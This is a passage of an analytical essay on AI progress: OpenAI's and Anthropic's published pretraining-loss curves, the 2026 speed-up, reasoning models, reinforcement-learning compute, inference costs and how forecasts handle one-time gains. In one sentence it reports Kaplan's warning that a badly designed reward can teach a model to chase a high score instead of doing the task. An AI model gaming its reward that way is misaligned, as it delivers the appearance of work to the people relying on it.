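In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the pretraining era was ending because developers had run out of internet text. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, said in an interview with Lee (*Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*) that Sutskever had claimed only that pretraining "as we know it" was ending. A few weeks later, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". He warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to better models.

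GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. In a discussion that Lockwood took notes on in *GPT 4.5*, the people who built the model said that each whole number in a GPT model's name stood for about 100 times as much compute, so half a step should mean about ten times as much. Many users thought the model was a small improvement for that much more compute, but OpenAI's staff still believed that they could predict a model's test loss in advance and that lower loss meant greater intelligence.

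GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, returns from pretraining seemed weaker than in the past, and GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model.

People meant different things when they said pretraining had stalled. Some meant that more compute no longer lowered the loss as scaling laws predicted. Others meant that companies had slowed the growth of their pretraining budgets, or that loss was still falling as predicted but models were gaining little useful ability from it. A company that builds several products on one pretrained model will also show no improvement in loss for a while, even if none of these claims is true. Without loss figures, outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart.

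### OpenAI's loss series

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Because the code isn't public, a model can't score well by memorising it. OpenAI's engineers already relied on this test when they built GPT-4.5.

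The table combines Pachocki's approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with more precise later ones from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
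| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | Not released | 0.732 | 2.08 |

On code, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and the newest internal model gives it about 48 percent. Both models' perplexities on code are much lower than GPT-3's 20.5 on Penn Treebank because code is far more predictable than ordinary prose.

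Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the next two years, up to o3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. He says pretraining recovered with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Benchmark results kept improving while loss was nearly flat, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that they began improving faster in April 2024.

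Part of this plateau probably reflects OpenAI's decision to keep building on similar pretrained models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, 0.904, and o3's is almost identical, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. If so, their losses are little more than one measurement of how good the company's pretraining was, repeated over a year.

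GPT-4.5 is better evidence that returns were weak, because OpenAI did train a much larger model. Its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. OpenAI later reached a loss of 0.732, so at least 0.178 of GPT-4's loss was avoidable. GPT-4.5 should therefore have lowered the loss by about 0.06 or more, but it achieved little more than half of that. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind fitted the formula to web text and OpenAI's naming convention is only an indirect guide to how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

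### METR's break in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results, leaving out the unreleased model. In the best fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

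The factor of seven makes 2026 look more unusual than it was. Loss dropped sharply in the earlier years and then plateaued, so a straight line describes that period badly. At 0.022 a year, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but the two models came out within about a year of each other. Loss fell perhaps twice as fast in 2026, at most, as it did between those two models.

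In another way, the factor of seven may be too low, because equal drops in loss get harder to achieve as a model improves. How much harder depends on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The table shows how much extra compute would have been needed to lower the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with no change in methods, based on the exponent from the corrected DeepMind formula.

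| Assumed unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss, o3 | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 0.761 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.261 | 11-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.302 | 0.161 | 34-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.202 | 0.061 | about 800-fold |

The top row is unrealistic, since nobody could predict every token of a program with certainty. But we can't tell from the data which of the other rows is right, so the same published curve is compatible with a moderate gain or an enormous one. Pachocki himself includes this problem in a list of the measure's weaknesses, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. He expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small drop brings a larger gain in intelligence.

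### What could have caused the break

Pachocki explains the speed-up in a footnote. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems doing some of the research. Because this explanation groups research and compute together, it leaves open the most important question for a forecaster, which is how much each contributed. If OpenAI used eleven times as much compute for GPT-6.2 Astra as for o3's pretrained model, and the unavoidable loss is 0.5, the increase in compute could explain the whole fall in loss. If it used the same amount, better methods and data must explain all of it.

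Three more facts about each model would help to separate the explanations, but companies rarely publish them. Its training compute would show how much of the fall came from spending. The date pretraining finished would show whether the break reflects faster progress or just a gap between training and release. Its loss on other text, such as news or scientific papers, would show whether the models got better at prediction in general or mainly at code.

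It is also odd that two broad measures of ability, METR's capability index and Epoch AI's, show no matching break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Benchmark scores reflect this skill but pretraining loss doesn't, so ability could rise steadily while progress alternated between lower loss and better use of output. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. The break in loss may also be partly an artefact.

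### Could the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that it is. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models than for judging any one of them, since every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually easy passage lowers the loss for all of them. The narrow range of text is a more serious problem, because training a model on more code will lower its loss on this test without improving its predictions of other writing as much.

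A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have affected the results. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o. If a tokeniser covers the same code with fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the average loss rises, even when the model is no worse. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's figures don't correct for this. If GPT-4.5's tokeniser needed just 3 percent fewer tokens than GPT-4's for the same code, that would account for the model's shortfall of about 0.026 against DeepMind's formula. The new tokeniser would then partly explain the plateau, at least between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But it can't explain why loss was flat from GPT-4o to o3, or why it fell so much in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

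With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokeniser. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's recent scores were low only because some of its own code had accidentally been included in its training text, another company's model should not have scored well below 0.9 too. But this is only one model, and its score doesn't show when the improvement happened.

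Loss can also change for technical reasons that have little to do with a model's final quality. 机器之心 lists several from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, including how quickly a developer shrinks the parameter adjustments at the end of training and whether the test text is formatted like the training text. OpenAI may have kept these factors constant, but some probably changed over four years and 13 models.

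### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI's decision to share its data but argued against using loss alone as a limit, mainly because loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws that shaped GPT-3.

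| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
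| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

机器之心, which lists these values, puts Fable 5.2's release in September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, according to Kaplan, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Claude's lower numbers therefore don't mean that Anthropic's models predict text better than OpenAI's.

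Three consecutive versions of Claude Sonnet have the same loss, probably because they again share one pretrained model or use very similar ones. Over longer periods, the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, so the pace barely changed among released models. If unreleased models are included, the rate since April 2026 is about 0.043 a year, roughly double.

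机器之心 says that the curve became clearly steeper in 2026, while METR sees a speed-up that is less clear than OpenAI's. METR's description fits the numbers better. METR attributes part of the contrast to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was not. The table has no figures between February 2025 and April 2026, so it doesn't show whether the loss fell gradually or suddenly in that period. Either way, the latest drop is large. The November internal model's loss is 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, about as much as Anthropic's loss fell in the whole year from mid-2024.

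### Most of the 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 study, made the same disclosure that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

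A budget of 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times GPT-3's and about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate that compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year implies a nearly 200-fold increase between GPT-4 and the middle of 2026. If GPT-4.5 really used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, then most of the 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.5, used less than half as much compute as it did.

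This is strong evidence against the view that progress after GPT-3's small successors required ever larger training runs. It also affects the efficiency estimates that rely on outsiders' guesses about compute. If those guesses were too high for recent Claude models, as McCandlish says they usually are, the studies credited compute with progress that came from better methods and data.

However, the disclosure covers only most of the models, and Anthropic hasn't said which ones. It also counts only individual training runs. Anthropic spends compute on experiments, on writing synthetic text and on larger models that may teach smaller ones, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A final run that uses little compute can therefore depend on research that used a great deal of it. "Algorithmic progress" may also include better training text.

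Anthropic had a political reason to publish the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define the models they regulate, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. But McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient. The company is therefore unlikely to have understated its compute to get lighter regulation.

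### A flat stretch followed by a steep one

A plateau in a company's loss curve shows that it has not released a better pretrained model, which can happen because it has run out of ideas or because it is putting its effort into something else. By the end of 2025, loss on OpenAI's curve had barely moved for almost three years, after developers had corrected the balance between model size and text and cleaned up their data. That would have looked like excellent evidence that the earlier gains were one-time improvements, but within months it was clear that pretraining was not exhausted.

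A steady trend doesn't fit the same data any better. At 0.022 a year, going from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken more than six years, but OpenAI did it in nineteen months. A series of separate gains at irregular intervals fits OpenAI's record better than either a single correction or a constant rate. Anthropic's smoother record suggests that the long gap at OpenAI was due more to the company's choices than to a limit that affected everyone.

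The curve does not rule out that the 2026 drop was a one-time gain. The drop covers only nine months, and if it came mostly from a large research and computing programme that OpenAI had been building up for years, the next few models may improve much less. But OpenAI's last plateau lasted almost three years, so even a year of slow progress from here would not show that the gains had ended.

Future plateaus may also be deliberate. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki's proposed limits would also hold loss constant. He expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the pace of 2026, or in about a year and a half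 at the average pace of the years before.

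## Were reasoning models another one-time gain?

Reasoning models were partly a one-time gain. A company's model scores jump when it first trains a model to reason at length, and this can happen only once. But since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best models have also improved more than twice as fast as before, and the faster pace lasted at least until mid-2026. Researchers disagree about what caused the faster pace, and therefore about how long it can continue.

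### Training on problems that a computer can check

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Users could already get a short version of this from earlier models by asking for it in the prompt. Reasoning models learn to do it through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known results or coding tasks with tests.

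In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the checker gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training program then makes every token in the correct attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. Attempts in which the model splits the problem into parts, identifies an error or tries another approach succeed more often, so the model learns to do these things more often without anyone demonstrating them.

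If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so this kind of training needs a pretrained model that can already sometimes solve some of the problems. It is also slow, because the model may write thousands of tokens for a single score, while next-token training gives feedback on every token. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as next-token training does.

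Developers can now also increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses for each answer. Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so Ord inferred the scale from the picture. In the chart for the next model, o3, the score rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which fits his reading.

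### Similar loss, very different scores

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan stresses that the later stage does not affect it. Two models with the same loss therefore had about equally good pretraining, and if their abilities differ, most of the difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

Kaplan paired the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 lists his figures. The last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI, whose scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

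| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed, but scores rose 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on the public one. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 and still scored about ten points lower. As IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out, a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

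Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public set-up, so comparisons between the two companies' models are unreliable. Comparisons within each company are more reliable, and the public scores closely match them.

These models also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning for reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three or four points higher than its predecessor before Anthropic had released any reasoning model, so other improvements in post-training account for roughly a third of Claude's rise. Such improvements seem to have mattered less at OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o twice in 2024. The model's public score rose by only about half a point between May and November, whereas o1 scored 14 points above the original GPT-4o.

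Two Chinese developers released more closely matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher. Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one trained to think at length scored 5.7 points higher than the other. These gains are less than half of o1's, but each is about as large as a year of progress among models that did not reason.

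In OpenAI's post on its loss figures, Jakub Pachocki puts more emphasis on pretraining. He says that GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, and that OpenAI built its reasoning models by drawing out this ability. The scores fit his account and Kaplan's equally well, because an ability that a model rarely uses does not show up on a benchmark. If he is right, reinforcement learning can draw only a limited amount of ability out of each pretrained model, but it can draw more out of a better one.

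### About ten times the training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Using the usual relationship between compute and benchmark scores, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of mathematics and science: GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME.

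GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on the public index, though that gain also reflects two years of other improvements. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 14 points. By this rough comparison, estimating that reasoning helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute looks reasonable and may even be low.

But the estimate applies to subjects in which long reasoning helps most, and it leaves out the compute needed to run the model. In Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning made the answers about 30 times longer. The model also did better at a fixed answer length, but more of the gain came from its ability to use longer answers. A developer who saves nine-tenths of the training compute may therefore use much of what was saved to answer users' questions.

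OpenAI made this trade-off again with GPT-5, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### The change of pace in 2024

The rate of progress rose along with the scores. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has increased by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A single tenfold gain would raise scores once without changing the later rate of progress.

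Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of ability. They fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and then repeated the test with more data.

On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of the exact rate.

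Those three measures were the capabilities index, a combined mathematics score and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because computers can check the answers.

The other measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up developers have not trained models for much. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in pace. If the lack of acceleration is real, the faster pace may be limited to the kinds of work developers chose to train models for.

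The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* earlier dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. In the same analysis, the time horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. If the change came before o1, reasoning models can't be its only cause, but the scores are noisy enough that the estimated date could be off by a few months.

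### A jump in level or a faster rate

"One-time gain" can describe a rise in level, after which progress returns to its old rate, or a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A long catch-up has features of both, because it speeds up progress for a few years but leaves only a higher level when it ends.

The table illustrates this with rounded figures from the public index. In September 2024, the best non-reasoning model scored about 133 and o1-mini about 137.

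| What happens after September 2024 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Sept 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, 6 points a year | 139 | 145 | 157 |
| Jump of 4 points, then 6 a year | 143 | 149 | 161 |
| Jump of 4 points, then 14 a year | 151 | 165 | 193 |
| Jump of 4 points, 14 a year for two years, then 6 a year | 151 | 165 | 177 |

A simple jump in scores no longer fits the evidence, because it would have put the best model at about 148 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. But a lasting increase in the rate of progress and a two-year catch-up would produce identical scores until September 2026, after which the gap between them would grow by 8 points a year. Distinguishing them before then requires knowing why progress sped up.

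### Nesov's catch-up argument

Vladimir Nesov had said that the gains from post-training were bounded unless reinforcement learning took off. After it did, he suggested in a 2025 comment on the time horizon that developers were quickly raising the compute for reinforcement learning from almost nothing to the scale of pretraining, which can happen only once. He argued that if the acceleration stopped soon afterwards, it would bring the older trend forward by less than a year in total.

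As long as reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can multiply it by ten while adding little to the total. Ord sets out the arithmetic in more detail.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |

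A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would raise the total cost about a million-fold. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

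The slowdown that this argument predicts has not appeared so far. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 ten months later, the best public score rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons that also kept growing, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

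On those figures, the time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months after that. But the plausible range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. If its time horizon is 5 hours, the last doubling time would be about eight months, and the acceleration would have ended.

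The gain is also larger than Nesov estimated, at least on the capabilities index. Fable 5 scored about 19 points above the old trend for June 2026, which is more than three years of progress at the old rate. Either the catch-up contributed much more than he thought or something else has added to the gain. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, and developers may also have made reinforcement learning more efficient, in which case adding up the compute used for it would understate its growth.

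*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same growth in reinforcement learning. It argues that if this training drives progress, then progress may depend less than people thought on how many chips companies buy, at least for now. That is right while reinforcement learning is a small share of the budget, but once it takes up half, companies have to buy chips quickly to keep growing it quickly.

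However, developers can increase the number of training environments as well as the amount of compute. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to 机器之心, and each new one can teach a skill that the others don't cover. Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward in even one environment can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task, so adding environments takes careful work in addition to compute.

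### One speed-up at each company

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the whole field seemed to speed up. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after, so the rate for the field as a whole has not doubled twice.

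The public scores support this pattern, although the exact rates depend on which models are used as endpoints. OpenAI's models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and about 14 a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's models gained about 13 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 22 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI systems are speeding up the company's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the rate could keep rising as the systems improve. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic instead got its speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, later than OpenAI did. In that case the faster rate might continue, but there would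 be no reason to expect another doubling from the same source.

Two points support nostalgebraist's reading. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. OpenAI's researchers now have strong coding agents, yet the company's public scores up to mid-2026 show no second change of pace.

The timing at Anthropic is harder to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025 and scored within a point of o1, but the faster trend began more than half a year later. If reasoning models explain the speedup, it would have to come from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than from reasoning itself. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell between early 2025 and April 2026, which could account for part of the rise.

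Mowshowitz says that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with little change in pace otherwise, but that METR's results for unreleased models make this argument untenable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, however, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR separated the effect of AI research assistance from that of more reinforcement learning.

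### The cost of longer answers

If reasoning models owe most of their gains to longer answers, developers may be able to repeat the gains only by making every answer more expensive. Ord asks whether the cost of running the best agents is growing faster than their time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete. If models can do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, their cost relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster, models become less competitive, and the longer tasks they can complete may be ones that nobody would pay a model to do.

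Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that the cost of using models has risen only in proportion to the value of the tasks they can do. In its analysis, a task at the limit of a model's time horizon costs about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and this share has not risen as models have improved. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, for example, a three-hour task would cost $300 for the person and $9 for the model, and a twelve-hour task would cost $1,200 for the person and $36 for the model.

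The 3 percent covers only successful attempts. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so paying for failed attempts of similar length would double the share to about 6 percent, not counting the cost of having someone check the results. Even so, models could use considerably more compute per task before they cost as much as people.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two ways a new model can improve. It can do more at the same low fraction of the human cost, or it can make good use of spending that would have been wasted on an older model. The essay attributes most progress in 2025 to the first kind, with some exceptions, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models probably depended on much more compute per problem. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably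 isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the same view in its title.

These findings are consistent with Ord's analysis of the first reasoning models. The gains from those models relied heavily on longer answers, while later models improved mostly without a rise in relative cost. The later progress therefore looks more repeatable than the initial gains.

High costs can also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release. The price of reaching a given level of ability then falls quickly, partly because developers use a large model's written reasoning to train smaller ones. Companies always pay the high price for the newest ability, but they can usually avoid it by waiting a year.

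### Why loss and ability sped up at different times

The capabilities index began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. It did not speed up in February 2026, when Cotra and Denain found that the loss began falling much faster. METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs could explain both observations. Under this explanation, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by using longer outputs better, and more of the improvement in 2026 came from pretraining. Techkoll notes that METR published the hypothesis in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

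If the hypothesis is right, the gains from reasoning had already begun to slow by 2026, at least at OpenAI, but better pretraining hid the slowdown. Nesov and Ord could then be right that the catch-up in reinforcement learning was ending, even though overall progress did not slow.

The gains from the two sources of ability can't simply be added together, though. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. If every drop of that size added 10 points, OpenAI's pace of 0.156 a year in 2026 would by itself have added about 56 points a year, four times the actual rate on the public index. Some of GPT-4.5's lead probably came from better post-training, and the fall in loss may be partly an artefact. The gains may also overlap, because a model that can check and correct its work doesn't have to predict each step correctly the first time as often.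 Better pretraining may therefore add fewer points to a reasoning model than it did to GPT-4.5.

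## How should a forecast treat a one-time gain?

A forecaster should include a one-time gain in the current level of model performance but not in the expected rate of improvement. Using this rule alone has produced forecasts that were too low, because developers have kept finding new one-time gains since GPT-3. The allowance for future one-time gains depends mainly on how much compute developers will have to look for them and how much AI systems speed up the search.

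### Splitting a ninefold gain

In a hypothetical example, the compute needed to train a model to a certain standard fell from 9 × 10^23 FLOP two years ago to 10^23 today, a ninefold gain in efficiency. These figures are consistent with very different forecasts.

| Explanation of the past gain | Yearly gain from now on | Gain over the next two years | Compute needed in two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
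| A steady rate | 3 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| One correction, now complete | none | none | 10^23 |
| A 3.7-fold correction and a steady remainder | 1.56 | 2.4 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

For the last row, the forecaster divides the total by the correction (9 / 3.7 ≈ 2.43) and takes the square root to get the yearly rate. Efficiency gains multiply, so subtracting the correction would wrongly leave 5.3, more than twice the true remainder.

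Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the Chinchilla correction at a factor of 3.7, but it could be as low as 1.5 under the corrected loss formula, which would leave a sixfold gain over two years. Dividing by the full 3.7 also removes too much if the correction was worth less alongside the other changes than it was alone.

### Allowing for gains that nobody has found yet

The forecast of 2.4 assumes no new correction will turn up, which would have been a poor assumption at any time since 2020. After developers rebalanced model size and the amount of training text, they found further gains in instruction tuning, better text, sparse expert models and training for reasoning, which Epoch AI credits with a faster pace of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell sharply in 2026. A forecaster who removed each gain from the trend as it appeared, and added nothing for the next one, would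 have underestimated progress every time.

One way to allow for new gains is to treat them as random events. Suppose that 3.7-fold corrections arrive once every four years on average, so that a two-year period contains 0.5 of them. The probability of exactly k corrections in two years is then:

e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k!

| New corrections in two years | Probability | Total gain, including the steady part |
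|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 2.4 |
| One | 30% | 9 |
| Two or more | 9% | 33 or more |

The most likely outcome is still 2.4, but there is a 39 percent chance of another ninefold gain or better. A single number between the two would describe an outcome this model doesn't allow. Extrapolation is safer over longer periods, because the chance of no correction falls to 8 percent over ten years.

The rate of one correction every four years is the weak point because it is invented. A forecaster who has seen one correction in two years has very little evidence about the long-run rate. The usual 90 percent interval for random events runs from about once in 40 years to more than twice a year.

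The main argument against extrapolating is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the supply of corrections may shrink. The calculation above assumes that it stays constant. Large steps are also rare. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the total gain in the decade to 2023 to two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Extending that trend means expecting something comparable to the Transformer without knowing what it would be. The successes since GPT-3 show that the supply had not run out by 2026, but not how much is left.

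### How much of the trend depends on growing compute?

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a forecast of efficiency is partly a forecast of budgets. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

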